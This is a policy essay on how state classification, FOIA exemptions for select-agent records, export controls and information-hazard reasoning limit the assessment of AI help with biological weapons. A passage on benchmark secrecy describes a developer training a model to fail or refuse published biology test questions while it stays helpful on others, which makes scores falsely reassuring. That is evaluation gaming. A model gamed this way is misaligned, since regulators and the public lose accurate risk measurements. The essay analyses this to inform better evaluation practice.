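# How Government Secrecy About Biological Threats Limits the Assessment of AI Risk

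## What governments restrict and what a risk assessment needs to know

General-purpose AI systems, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, can explain laboratory methods, find the mistake in a failed experiment and combine scattered scientific literature into one answer. They might also help someone who wants to start an epidemic. AI developers and governments have been trying to work out how much they would help, because the answer affects which safeguards a system needs before release.

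They do not have a good answer. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, gives the reasons in Box 2.3. Some are legal. A researcher who studies how far AI helps with weapons work may inadvertently break national security law or breach the treaties that ban biological and chemical weapons. Others concern information hazards, the risks that arise from spreading true information. A careful public account of where a chatbot helped most would help attackers as well as regulators. Governments also often classify the relevant data, which means they formally mark it as damaging to national security if disclosed and open it only to people with a clearance and a need to know.

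The legal limits affect uplift studies most. These studies compare how well people do a task with an AI system and with a baseline such as internet search. Nobody can lawfully run such a study on a real weapon, so researchers use harmless proxy tasks, such as growing low-risk bacteria. Bengio and colleagues judge that this leaves an evidence gap, which adds to already substantial uncertainty about the size of the risk.

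Box 2.3 does not show how much of the uncertainty comes from secrecy, how much from the ban on realistic experiments, and how much from the rarity of biological attacks. Bengio and colleagues associate the classified data particularly with the use of AI by states, but the decisions developers have taken mostly concerned novices. In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each released a system with extra safeguards. OpenAI called its step precautionary because it lacked definitive evidence, and Anthropic said it could not rule out that further testing would show a dangerous level of capability. If the classified data is mainly about states, releasing it might help with those decisions less than one would hope.

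### What the state restricts

In the United States, classification rests on Executive Order 13526. Officials may classify information only if it belongs to one of eight subjects and they could reasonably expect its release to damage national security in some way they can identify or describe. *Exemption 1*, a page on FOIA Wiki (FOIA is the Freedom of Information Act), lists the subjects, which include intelligence sources and methods, the vulnerabilities of infrastructure, and the development, production or use of weapons of mass destruction. The order has three levels of secrecy, and the highest is for information whose release could do "exceptionally grave damage" (Code of Federal Regulations, *EO 13526*, 2010).

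An intelligence file on a group that has tried to obtain a pathogen, for example, might cover who the members were, how far they got, what stopped them, and which informant exposed them. Someone evaluating an AI system doesn't need the informant's name but would very much want to know what stopped the group, since a chatbot might remove that obstacle.

The order complicates testing in two ways. First, leaked information stays classified, so officials who recognise a secret in a chatbot's answer are not free to confirm it, even if the same fact is already on a public website. Second, contractors who come across information that may need classifying must send it to the responsible agency, which has 30 days to decide. An evaluator under government contract may therefore lose the right to publish a result after obtaining it.

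Governments can classify their tests of AI systems and the results, as well as information about biological threats. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June 2026, calls for a classified benchmarking process to decide which AI systems count as "covered frontier models". According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the decision depends on a system's cyber capabilities, and the tasks that the Service lists include no equivalent process for biological capabilities.

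Controlled unclassified information requires no clearance, but law or government policy restricts its sharing. An official survey of weak points in a laboratory's security would be an example. For outside evaluators, the effect is often much the same as classification because they cannot get the document, though a contractor with an official reason to read it sometimes can.

Export control depends on the recipient as well as the content. It limits which foreigners may receive certain goods, software and know-how. US law also treats sharing controlled know-how with a foreign national inside the country as a "deemed export" to that person's country. A testing team in California may therefore need a licence before it shows some technical material to a foreign virologist on its own staff.

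A separate rule covers laboratory records. The US government keeps a list of "select agents", the pathogens and toxins that could severely threaten public health, and every laboratory that holds one must register unless an exemption applies. The resulting national database records who has what, and where. Congress closed it to FOIA requests in the Public Health Security and Bioterrorism Preparedness and Response Act of 2002, and the rule now stands as subsection (h) of the U.S. Code's *Enhanced control of dangerous biological agents and toxins*. In answer to such a request, federal agencies may not release:

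- registration and transfer documents, or information from them that identifies a particular holder or its agents;
- the database itself, or any compilation that gives site-specific details;
- the security measures at a particular site or for a particular transfer;
- notifications that an agent has escaped, gone missing or fallen to a thief;
- the identifying parts of inspection reports, if the agency determines that their release would endanger public health or safety.

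Congress made the rule retroactive to 1996, according to the lines just before the start of the *Agricultural Bioterrorism Protection Act of 2002* (2002), a subtitle of the same statute. Section 212(h) of that subtitle is a secrecy clause with nearly identical wording for agents under the Department of Agriculture. The National Select Agent Registry's *Freedom Of Information Act* page reproduces the clause.

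The exemption is narrower than classification. It applies only to releases under FOIA, does not authorize agencies to withhold anything from Congress, and does not cover summary or statistical information, so a yearly total of losses can be public. Agencies can withhold the details of a particular case, including which agent was lost, which laboratory lost it, and whether someone miscounted the vials or an insider carried one out. The difference between a miscount and a theft is most of what makes such details useful for estimating risk. It is hard to say how often agencies invoke the exemption. ProPublica's *42 USC 262a(h)(1)(C)*, part of a compilation of FOIA denials from around 2008 and 2009, counts 20 uses of the clause on security measures by the Department of Health and Human Services and 5 by the Department of Defense. These figures are old and leave out requests that people didn't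 bother to make.

### What private parties withhold by choice

Companies' safety reports often give a conclusion without the data behind it, and none of these rules explains why. Bengio and colleagues observe that developers and researchers publish their biological and chemical test results in varying detail, or withhold them entirely because of their sensitivity. In many cases no law requires them to withhold anything. A company may fear that a table of results would show an attacker where to start. It may also be worried about trade secrets, lawsuits or its reputation. An outsider cannot tell which of these reasons applies.

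The remedy for secrecy depends on whether the state forbids disclosure or a private party chooses to withhold information. People who disclose classified or export-controlled material without permission risk prosecution, and only a government can relax the rule. A company can publish its own test results whenever it chooses, unless a legal restriction also applies. The two kinds of secrecy overlap when a developer is unsure whether a result falls under export control. The developer then has a good reason not to publish, and it is hard to tell whether the law or the developer's own preference kept the result private.

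### A formula for expected attacks

Which of these gaps matter most depends on what a risk estimate consists of. The simplest version is an expected count. Sort the people who might attempt a biological attack into classes, say lone individuals, organised groups and states. Then, for a given AI system *m*:

**E(m) = Σᵢ Nᵢ × pᵢ × sᵢ(m)**

Here Nᵢ is the number of actors in class *i*, pᵢ is the chance that any one of them makes an attempt in a given year, and sᵢ(m) is the chance that an attempt succeeds when the actor can use the system. The sum over the classes, E, is the expected number of successful attacks per year. The increase due to the system is E minus the same sum calculated with the success rates the actors would have without it.

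Some invented numbers illustrate this. Suppose there are 1,000 lone individuals, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of making an attempt in a given year, or one attempt a year on average. One attempt in 1,000 succeeds without the AI system, and 3 in 1,000 succeed with it. Suppose there are also ten organised groups, each with a 2% yearly chance of making an attempt, and their attempts succeed 5% of the time without the system and 6% with it.

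| Class (invented figures) | Attempts per year | Attacks per year without AI | Attacks per year with AI | Added |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lone individuals | 1.0 | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.002 |
| Organised groups | 0.2 | 0.010 | 0.012 | 0.002 |
| Total | 1.2 | 0.011 | 0.015 | 0.004 |

In this example, the AI system raises the rate of successful attacks from one in about 91 years to one in about 67. The individuals and the groups each account for half of the increase, though a laboratory test would have shown a threefold gain for the individuals and a gain of only a fifth for the groups. If there are actually 10,000 such individuals, the increase from them is ten times as large, and testing the AI system could not show this.

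Developers take roughly this position. Their safety frameworks set thresholds for s and leave out N and p. *BioTIER* (2026), a benchmark paper that reviews current practice, describes Anthropic's approach using Claude Opus 4.8 as its example. Anthropic applied stronger safeguards because the model could plausibly help people with a basic technical background towards a known kind of biological weapon. It also judged that the model had not reached its next threshold, "CB-2", which concerns help to experts pursuing a novel one. Each threshold covers only the success term, s, for one class of actor.

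The formula is crude and could mislead in at least three ways. First, it counts attacks but ignores their size, though one attack by a state programme might kill far more people than many by amateurs. A fuller version would multiply each class's term by the expected harm per attack. Second, it treats the terms as independent, which they are not. A person who believes that a chatbot can help may be more likely to try, so the system can raise p as well as s. It may raise p even if the belief is false. Third, s depends on which version of a system an actor can use, with or without safeguards, and on what other resources the actor has. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) similarly grades biological AI tools by how their capability, accessibility and possible consequences interact, and treats the grade as changing with context.

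### Who holds the evidence

The evidence for the different terms lies in different hands.

| Term | Who has evidence | What is missing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| N, number of actors | Intelligence agencies and police, for people they already watch; developers, for users whose requests look suspicious | People who have drawn no attention: nobody knows |
| p, yearly chance of an attempt | Intelligence agencies, from past and failed plots | Enough cases for a firm rate: nobody has them |
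| s without AI | Laboratories, from ordinary practice; governments, from old weapons programmes and failed plots | Public detail on where real attempts broke down |
| s with AI | Developers, who have the models, the test results and the user data; laboratories that run uplift studies | A direct measurement: nobody can lawfully make one |

The word "Nobody" appears three times in the right-hand column, each time for something that is unknown for reasons other than secrecy. Hersman, a former director of the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency, complains that knowledge of how hostile actors seek out dangerous AI capabilities will stay behind "highly classified walls", but she grants that real cases of biological misuse are rare, while cyberattacks are common and fairly predictable (Hersman (2026), in *Before the Next Mythos Moment*). If few people have tried, the secret record of attempts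 must be short too. Intelligence agencies probably know a good deal about particular groups but less about how often people attempt misuse overall.

Some of the evidence is split between AI developers and government agencies. A developer can see that an account has asked a string of worrying questions, but not that its owner belongs to a group under surveillance. The agency watching the group may never see the questions. Either piece of evidence alone could look harmless. Government and industry have at least some established ways of exchanging such information in cybersecurity, but according to Hersman, no such mechanism existed in advance for biology.

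The main obstacle to estimating s is weak experimental evidence. Bengio and colleagues report that earlier uplift studies found little or no effect, often with small and possibly unrepresentative groups of participants, while a later one found substantial help on proxy tasks. They describe an open dispute over whether AI mainly makes capable people more efficient or brings novices within reach of a weapon. In the formula, this is a dispute over which sᵢ AI changes, and a larger study with harmless materials could help settle it without any secret information.

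### The parties

AI developers, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in this field, know the most about what their systems can do. They can test a model before adding its safeguards, they have records of what users ask, and they decide whether the model has crossed thresholds they set themselves. They usually lack the intelligence needed to identify who is likely to misuse a model.

Private evaluators, such as the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the research institute RAND, work outside the companies. According to Homeland Security News Wire, these two analysed the transcripts of a 2025 laboratory study by a third private evaluator, Active Site, and found that the AI systems had often given novices wrong advice. Such work needs no clearance, but it does require access to the models, the transcripts and a laboratory. Some private evaluators also work with the government. In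 October 2026, the AI company Scale published a chemistry benchmark, which FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes as a tool to help agencies judge the risk of AI models in chemistry.

CAISSI, the partner in that project, is the US Commerce Department unit that tests the most capable ("frontier") AI models. Until autumn 2026 it was called CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Its official page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, gives it the task of leading "unclassified evaluations" of capabilities that may threaten national security, including biosecurity, and of coordinating with the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and the intelligence agencies. In spring 2026 CAISI also announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that allow testing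 in classified environments. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations. Developers often supplied models with reduced or no safeguards, and experts from other agencies could take part through the TRAINS Taskforce. On paper, then, the unit is the only place where someone who has read the classified threat files might test a model without its full safeguards.

In practice, the US government's AI-testing unit is small and publishes less than it did. In June 2026, Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* reported, from unnamed sources, that administration officials had told the unit to stop publishing its assessments of models while agencies carried out the new executive order. Publication did not stop immediately or completely, since NIST lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model that the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June. In October,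 CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that three of the unit's senior officials would move to the White House, which a White House official attributed to problems coordinating with the Commerce Department. By November, according to an Associated Press story in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), the unit had stopped publishing its research and had no permanent leader. Two former officials told the AP that the unit's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

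Officials stopped releasing the unit's assessments, but nothing in these accounts suggests that anyone classified them. This kind of restriction fits neither the legal categories nor private withholding. It may be the most harmful kind for the public, because it removed findings that a civilian agency had been free to share.

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) does comparable work for the British government and also provides the secretariat of the *International AI Safety Report*. According to figures in ABC News, CAISI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of UK AISI's budget, which would be near $80 million. Even with more money, UK AISI's evaluators can see restricted American information only if the US government agrees to share it.

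US law treats information about the design of nuclear weapons as secret from its creation, whoever produces it. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Energy Department that maintains the country's nuclear weapons, has staff with the clearances to judge whether an AI system's answer comes too close to that information. Biology has no equivalent rule, and most of the underlying science is in open journals.

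Intelligence agencies hold files on people and groups who might attack, which others lack. They also have the least reason to share these files, because a single disclosed detail can expose its source.

There are four main views on how to respond. One is that threat information should stay secret, and detailed test results should be kept secret too, because a dangerous detail cannot be withdrawn once it is public. A second is that the problem lies in export and weapons laws, which legislators wrote to control shipments and arsenals but which also restrict safety testing. Supporters of this view want legal protection for that testing. Hersman argues for a third, that government and AI companies should set up standing channels for sharing sensitive threat information with cleared staff and evaluators. The fourth is that conclusions should not be trusted if outsiders cannot check them. Its supporters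 want the evidence published with only the dangerous details removed, and independent researchers free to test it.

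## The case for keeping threat information and test results secret

Officials who want threat information to stay secret are right that they can release a withheld file later but can't recall one that is already on the internet. A mistaken release might contribute to an epidemic, whereas a mistaken refusal leaves the public debate about AI worse informed, so it seems sensible to err on the side of secrecy. AI developers can apply similar reasoning when they publish a conclusion about biological risk but withhold the test results behind it.

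All this assumes that true information can do serious harm, which runs against the habits of most scientists.

### Facts, ideas and attention

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) catalogues the ways true information can cause harm. A data hazard comes from a specific fact, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard comes from a general approach, which a capable group can turn into a working method without further help. Sometimes just demonstrating that something is possible creates the same hazard. An attention hazard comes from pointing out something that is already public. Bostrom explains that an adversary must search countless ways of doing harm to find a good one, so singling out a few shortens the search.

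Publishing detailed results of an AI system's biological tests could create all three hazards. The hazards affect different terms in the formula for expected attacks, where p is the yearly chance that someone attempts an attack and s is the chance that the attempt succeeds.

| Hazard | Possible example in a test report | Term it mainly raises |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Data | The full text of the model's most useful answer | s |
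| Idea | A description of an approach that the model suggested and the experts had not expected | s |
| Attention | A finding that the model helped far more with one kind of attack than with others | p, and s for attackers who would have chosen badly |

The attention hazard is especially awkward for safety researchers, because their job is to point out which dangers matter most. Bostrom's catalogue gives possible reasons for secrecy, but he explicitly leaves open how common harms from information are and how they compare with its benefits.

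Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018), in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, tried to identify when disclosing biological information is hazardous. Many attacks would require several pieces of knowledge. Disclosing one piece is less hazardous the more of the others remain unknown, and the most hazardous piece to disclose is the one that is hardest to discover.

Some invented numbers show why. Suppose an attack requires three pieces of knowledge, and an attacker has independent chances of 50%, 50% and 10% of finding them. The chance of finding all three is 2.5%. Publishing one of the easy pieces doubles it to 5%, while publishing the hard one raises it tenfold, to 25%. If the chances were 10% for each piece, publishing one would still multiply the total by ten, but only from 0.1% to 1%. (Real chances are not independent, since a person who can find one piece is probably better than average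 at finding the next.)

How much secrecy makes sense also depends on the likely attackers. A few sophisticated ones will probably discover an easily found fact for themselves, so publishing it does little harm and may help defenders. If the attackers are numerous and unskilled, not knowing that fact could stop most of them. Developers' recent safeguards have mostly concerned novices, and the threat from novices is a fairly strong reason to withhold details of where a model helped. It is a much weaker reason to hide what is known about state weapons programmes, whose scientists don't need such hints.

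The main objection to secrecy is that it hides mistakes as well as dangerous facts. Lewis and colleagues describe a 2013 case in which researchers reported a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins failed to neutralise and, with the journal's agreement, withheld its genetic sequence. This limited the number of groups that could work on a treatment and delayed the discovery that the alarm was largely false. When other laboratories received strains of the organism, their results contradicted the original findings about both the sequence and the antitoxins. A developer's unpublished finding about whether its model gives dangerous help could be wrong in the same way.

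Lewis and colleagues accept that wider disclosure may have been better in that case, because the worst plausible outcome was a new terror weapon with limited reach. They are less ready to say so about a 2001 paper in which Australian researchers reported a modified mouse virus that killed vaccinated mice. The worst case there was an attack with a smallpox virus altered to escape the vaccine, and they think publication may need stronger justification. They also think uncertainty about a hazard is usually a reason for caution, since underestimating a hazard tends to do more harm than overestimating it.

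This last principle supports secrecy less than it first appears to. Lewis and colleagues conclude from it that information clarifying the size of a hazard is very valuable, and the results of AI safety tests are that kind of information. Someone has to see them, but the principle doesn't settle whether that should be a few cleared officials or the whole scientific community.

### The al-Qaeda memo

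The standard example of an attention hazard is a message that Ayman al-Zawahiri, Osama bin Laden's deputy, sent to the head of al-Qaeda's military committee on 15 April 1999. He had been reading a book about chemical and biological weapons. He wrote that despite their extreme danger, "we only became aware of them when the enemy drew our ..." by repeatedly expressing concern that people could make them simply, from easily available materials.

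The message is reasonably well sourced. The Combating Terrorism Center at the US Military Academy reproduces it in the article *Revisiting al-Qa`ida's Anthrax Program*, from a 2004 magazine piece by Alan Cullison, the reporter who had obtained the group's computer files in Kabul. Fox News' *Computer Reveals Al Qaeda Files* reports that a looter sold the files for $1,100, and relays the Wall Street Journal's statement that US officials had confirmed they were authentic.

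Al-Zawahiri's account of his own motives is less certain. He didn't name the warning he had in mind, but it may have been one that William Cohen, then the US defence secretary, gave on television in November 1997. Cohen held up a five-pound bag of sugar and said that the same amount of anthrax spores could kill half the population of Washington. George Tenet, a former director of the CIA, instead traced al-Qaeda's interest to the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo's nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995. Al-Qaeda had also had a committee on weapons of mass destruction since the early 1990s. According to another article from the Combating Terrorism Center, the group's chemical and biological work escalated some time after it moved to Afghanistan in 1996, but that escalation may or may not have come before Cohen's broadcast. The warnings perhaps encouraged an interest that already existed.

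Lewis and colleagues describe an older example of the same pattern. When Western powers publicly renounced biological weapons in the Geneva Protocol of 1925, Japan inferred that those powers thought the weapons were useful and started its own programme.

Whatever started al-Qaeda's effort, awareness alone did not get it far. The programme's budget was between $2,000 and $4,000, and the first microbiologist it recruited failed to obtain a dangerous strain. The warnings may have raised p without raising s much. But al-Zawahiri also wrote that finding a specialist would be the "fastest, safest, and cheapest way" forward, and a capable AI system might one day substitute for one. Lewis and colleagues consider information that can substitute for a scarce resource particularly hazardous. An attention hazard that was fairly harmless in 1999 could be worse when the people it reaches have better help.

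Critics of secrecy read the memo differently. Cohen was a senior official who made a simplified, frightening claim in public, and al-Zawahiri could hear it without any scientist publishing anything. The Carnegie Endowment's *Exaggerating the Threat of Bioterrorism* (2006) approvingly quotes Milton Leitenberg, a biological weapons scholar at the University of Maryland, who argued that people had "systematically and deliberately exaggerated" the threat for a decade. If al-Qaeda took an interest because officials had described the weapons as easy to make, public evidence of how hard they were to make might have discouraged the group.

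An advocate of secrecy can rightly reply that sober evidence would also have shown which obstacles mattered, but secrecy can draw attention too. Bostrom warns that clumsy suppression often backfires, because an adversary who notices that someone is hiding an idea may infer that it is valuable. Lewis and colleagues make a similar point about late attempts at secrecy, and the quarrel over two bird flu papers in 2011 publicised the work that government advisers wanted to keep out of print. Avoiding attention is therefore a stronger reason for secrecy when nobody outside knows the information exists. AI developers have already announced that some models might help people make biological weapons, so anyone who was going to take an interest for that reason has had the chance. Withholding the details can still keep specific facts and ideas from attackers.

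### Dangerous combinations of public facts

Defenders of secrecy argue that it is useful even though most of the relevant biology is already public, because harmless facts can become dangerous when somebody combines them. The US government made the same argument about combining facts in court in 1979, in a case about the hydrogen bomb.

The writer Howard Morland had used public material and interviews with scientists and Energy Department employees to figure out how the bomb worked. When *The Progressive*, a monthly magazine, planned to publish his article, the department sued under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 to stop publication. Under that act, nuclear weapons designs are secret from their creation, or "born secret" as lawyers call it, even when they come from a private citizen who has never seen a secret document. Zhang and Henderson recount in *AI “Born Secret”?* that the government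 conceded the underlying science was in the public domain, but argued that the danger came from presenting "certain concepts never heretofore disclosed in conjunction with one another".

Judge Robert Warren agreed, with some apprehension, and issued a preliminary injunction against the article in the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin's *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979). The encyclopedia entry *U.S. v. The Progressive* describes it as the first injunction of its kind in American history. In September a newspaper printed another amateur's account of much the same ideas, and the government dropped the case. The Seventh Circuit's *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979), dated 1 October, records only the dismissal, and no appeal court ever decided whether the compilation argument was sound.

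The outcome weakens that argument, because if two amateurs can assemble the same public facts within a year, suppressing one amateur's work achieves very little. The argument also has no obvious limit, since every textbook and review article brings together facts that were previously apart. Its defenders can fairly reply that most people could not do what Morland did, which took a good deal of time and skill. A government that cannot stop everyone may still gain something by keeping the finished product from people who couldn't have made it.

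AI systems reduce the time and skill required because they can search the literature, discard what is wrong or irrelevant, and explain how the rest fits together. For the attacker with a 10% chance of finding each of three pieces of knowledge, a system that doubled each chance would raise the chance of finding all three from 0.1% to 0.8%, even if every fact it supplied was already public. Testing only whether the model reveals secrets would not detect this increase.

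Zhang and Henderson think a court would likely apply the Atomic Energy Act to a model that assembled a bomb design from public sources. If a company keeps the model on its own servers and can filter the model's answers, perhaps only the answers are secret. If the company has released the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and users can extract the design from them, the weights themselves may be born secret, and the company could not take them back.

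They also point out that the Act could perversely give a developer's lawyers a reason to prefer silence about the nuclear risks of its models. The Act penalises people who disclose such data with reason to believe that someone will use it to injure the United States. Judge Warren seems to have taken that belief for granted once the government had shown that the information was potentially harmful. A developer's public warning might therefore be evidence against it.

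Biology has no born-secret rule. The closest thing is a provision in Executive Order 13526 that lets officials classify a compilation of unclassified items if the combination reveals something new that meets the usual tests for secrecy. But the order covers only information that the government owns, produces, commissions or controls. Officials could use it to classify a CAISI report on how a model had combined published papers, but not the same finding by a company working independently. Export controls might still apply to the company's finding.

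A born-secret rule for biology would be very hard to write. Lewis and colleagues argue that no clear line separates biological information that is useful only for harm from the rest, since research on how a drug works may also suggest how a pathogen could resist it. A rule broad enough to cover the dangerous combinations of information would make a large part of ordinary medicine secret. Zhang and Henderson are doubtful even about the nuclear version. They suggest that if ordinary people can use AI models to reconstruct nuclear secrets, governments should perhaps rely less on restricting information and more on downstream controls.

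A nuclear weapon design is useless without plutonium or enriched uranium, so governments can limit the threat by controlling those materials. Controlling materials is less effective in biology. Lewis and colleagues observe that the main security concern is shifting from biological materials to biological information, as it becomes easier to make the material from the information. Advocates of secrecy are right that restricting information matters more in biology than in nuclear physics, although it is also harder to do.

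### Informants and exam papers

Some information could expose its source even if it gave an attacker no technical help. Suppose an agency announces that a group abandoned its plans after failing to recruit a microbiologist. If only four members knew about the failure, the group now has a short list of suspected informants. It may kill one of them, or change how it communicates, and the agency will learn nothing more. Bostrom uses the broad term "enemy hazard" for information that strengthens an opponent, and gives counter-intelligence as an example of work to reduce it.

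Agencies apply this reasoning even to documents that journalists already have. The Wall Street Journal published material from the computer it had bought in Kabul. Fox News reported that a US intelligence official told the Associated Press that al-Qaeda appeared to have used the machine, but wouldn't say whether American intelligence had a copy of the hard drive. From an answer, the group's surviving members would have learned something about which of their plans were compromised.

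Publishing what an agency learned without saying how, as critics of secrecy usually suggest, may still expose individual cases if there are few of them. An evaluator of AI systems wants to know which obstacles defeat real groups, and "lack of a trained microbiologist" identifies nobody if it summarises a dozen cases. But the agency may have only three or four, and the people involved could then recognise their own.

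Delayed disclosure is a better answer. Much of the public knowledge of al-Qaeda's biological work comes from captured papers and from intelligence officers who talked about the arrests and interrogations years later. The Combating Terrorism Center used such material to report that the group's first recruit had complained of too little money and failed to get the strain he wanted. The disclosure did little harm because the programme had collapsed by then and most of those involved had been through custody. The need to protect sources is a strong reason for secrecy during an investigation, but much weaker twenty years later. A long delay would still serve AI developers poorly, because they have to decide about a new model within weeks.

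Publishing test questions can also make a model's score inaccurate. Developers train language models on text from the internet, so if an evaluator publishes a biology test with its answers, copies may end up in the training data of later models. A model that has seen the test can reproduce the answers without being able to solve similar problems, and its score will then overstate how much it could help an attacker. A developer could also train its model to refuse or fail the published questions while it remained helpful with questions the test left out. The score would then understate how much the model could help an attacker, which is the worse error because it is falsely reassuring.

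The *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a statement of research priorities that grew out of a conference of more than 100 participants, recommends keeping evaluation materials secure and maintaining them over time so that developers are less able to game them. The recommendation is aimed at deliberate gaming, but keeping the materials secure also guards against accidental leakage.

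However, a secret test is hard to criticise. Outsiders who see only the final score cannot tell whether the questions are ambiguous, the answer key contains errors, or the test measures recall of facts that have little to do with carrying out an attack. This problem is especially severe for classified benchmarks, such as those the US government ordered in 2026. Evaluators can partly address it by keeping the current questions private, publishing a sample of harmless ones with an explanation of how they wrote them, and releasing the remaining harmless questions when the test is retired. Leakage is a reason for a developer to hide the questions, but not the score, the number of participants or the margin of error.

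### The presumption of openness and the secret projects of 2001

American policy has long treated secrecy in science as the exception. National Security Decision Directive 189, which President Reagan signed in 1985, set the rule that "to the maximum extent possible, the products of fundamental research remain unrestricted". Under the directive, when national security requires an exception, officials should use formal classification. Executive Order 13526 prohibits them from classifying basic scientific research that is not clearly related to national security.

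These rules give AI safety research only limited protection. The directive defines fundamental research as work whose results researchers ordinarily publish and share widely, and contrasts it with proprietary research. A university's study of whether chatbots help students grow harmless bacteria would probably qualify, but a developer's internal test of an unreleased model probably would not. The limit in the executive order would do little to prevent the government from classifying its own study of whether an AI system helps with biological weapons, because such a study is clearly related to national security. Defenders of secrecy can therefore accept the presumption of openness and still keep most of the information they care about secret.

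Defenders of secrecy have more trouble with its effects on trust. In September 2001 the *New York Times* revealed that US agencies had been running secret projects on biological weapons. One agency had built and tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomb. Another had assembled a small production plant from commercially available equipment to see whether a terrorist could do the same, and a third planned to make a genetically modified strain of anthrax bacteria that Russian scientists had described. Officials said the projects were all defensive, and the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans such weapons, permits defensive research. But the United States had not mentioned the projects in the annual declarations that members of the treaty exchange, and weeks earlier it had rejected a draft agreement on inspections. Other governments and a number of American arms control experts thought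 the work looked uncomfortably close to the weapons development that the treaty forbids.

Officials had a legitimate reason for secrecy, because describing the projects would have revealed to adversaries which threats worried the United States and how easily someone could build a small germ factory. Such a disclosure is both an idea hazard and an attention hazard. But secrecy also made a defensive programme hard to distinguish from an offensive one, and other countries might respond to a suspected offensive programme by starting their own. The executive order forbids officials to classify information to conceal a breach of the law or avoid embarrassment, but a foreign government cannot check whether they comply.

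The concern continued after 2001. A few years later, *Bioweapons*, a review in Issues in Science and Technology of one of Leitenberg's books, predicted a dramatic increase in classified research to assess threats, including research exploring possible new weapons agents. Classified testing of AI systems could arouse similar suspicions. To find out how much a model without safeguards would help an attacker, government scientists have to take the attacker's role, and to outsiders this may resemble the early stages of a weapons project. A government could reduce the suspicion by announcing that the tests exist, what they are for, who oversees them and which kinds of work are prohibited, while keeping the questions and answers secret. The announcement would reveal very little to potential attackers, who already know that governments test these systems.

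## How export controls and weapons law obstruct safety testing

Private testers also play the attacker, and the law may treat the answers they get from AI systems as weapons know-how. Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel (2025), in *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity*, argue that American rules against the spread of biological weapons now hinder tests of whether AI systems help people make such weapons. They develop the argument further in a white paper. They note that many leading biosecurity experts are not American, and that developers want evaluations finished within weeks. For example, a recent paper in *Science* that exposed weaknesses in the screening of synthetic DNA orders, and helped to patch them, had co-authors at institutions in the United States, Switzerland and Britain.

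### Two regimes for biological know-how

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover dual-use goods and know-how. In biology, they control dangerous pathogens and toxins, as well as what the regulations call "technology", the information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item, such as a company's proprietary notes on producing ricin. According to *Using Export Controls to Reduce Biorisk*, a forum post, the controlled pathogens include the select agents that American laboratories must register and those on the list of the Australia Group. The Group's 43 members, including most Western allies, work to stop the spread of chemical and biological weapons.

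The International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) are narrower and stricter than the EAR. The State Department's Directorate of Defense Trade Controls (DDTC) administers them, mainly with fighter jets and missiles in mind. But they also cover biological agents that someone has designed or modified for military purposes, and the "technical data" needed to develop or produce them. Almost every transfer of this data to a foreigner needs permission, whereas many transfers to allied countries under the EAR need no licence. The few ITAR exemptions generally exclude biological agents.

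Which export-control regime applies depends on what a model's answer contains. An explanation of how to produce a listed pathogen probably falls under the EAR, and advice on turning it into a military weapon probably falls under the ITAR. Testers can't be sure beforehand which kind of answer they will get. Bloomfield and colleagues warn that even an informal conversation with a foreign colleague about how a model could help weaponise anthrax might count as an export under the ITAR.

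According to Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies*, both regimes define controlled information by its purpose, regardless of whether a person or a machine produced it.

### Why test results are rarely exempt

These controls do not cover most biological knowledge, because both regimes exempt information that is already public. The EAR exempt "published" information and fundamental research. The ITAR exempt general scientific principles and information in the "public domain", but information counts as public domain only if it is available through certain channels, such as bookshops, public libraries and university research of the kind scientists ordinarily publish. A document on an open website may therefore be exempt from the EAR but not from the ITAR.

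A confidential test report doesn't qualify under either exemption, since the company hasn't made it available to the public. Just Security gives two reasons to doubt that the model's answers qualify, even if the model learned everything from public papers. A model can combine scattered facts into guidance that no single source contains, and it gives each answer to one user, which isn't publication. The first reason resembles the government's argument in the *Progressive* case about combining public facts. It also means that developers are most likely to lose the exemption for the results that matter most, because an answer that only repeats a textbook shows little uplift.

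The EAR's exemption for published information perversely favours public release over confidential sharing. A company might need a licence to send its results in confidence to one foreign virologist, but if it put them on a public website, they would generally count as "published" and anyone could then share them without a licence. The State Department has tried to prevent people from avoiding the licence requirement in this way for ITAR data, by taking the view that they need its permission before publishing such data.

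Someone also has to decide which answers the rules cover. An expert typically needs hours to compare the technical details with the regulations, and an evaluation may produce thousands of answers. *Preventing Biological Weapons Proliferation* (Smith, Brockmann and Bromley, 2026) discusses using AI to classify items for export control, which might eventually speed this up. According to Just Security, current automated systems can't make these judgements reliably.

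### Deemed exports and the ban on assisting weapons work

Both regimes include the deemed-export rule, so an American in Washington who sends controlled results to a British colleague in Palo Alto is exporting them to Britain, as Bloomfield and colleagues point out. Both regimes count green-card holders as US persons, so the rule mostly affects employees and academics on temporary visas. Sending controlled results to evaluators who work abroad is an ordinary export.

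The EAR also restrict what Americans do anywhere in the world. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that US persons, including companies, may not support the development, production or use of biological weapons, even if no American goods or know-how are involved. The ban covers any service that a person knows "may assist or benefit" the design of such a weapon.

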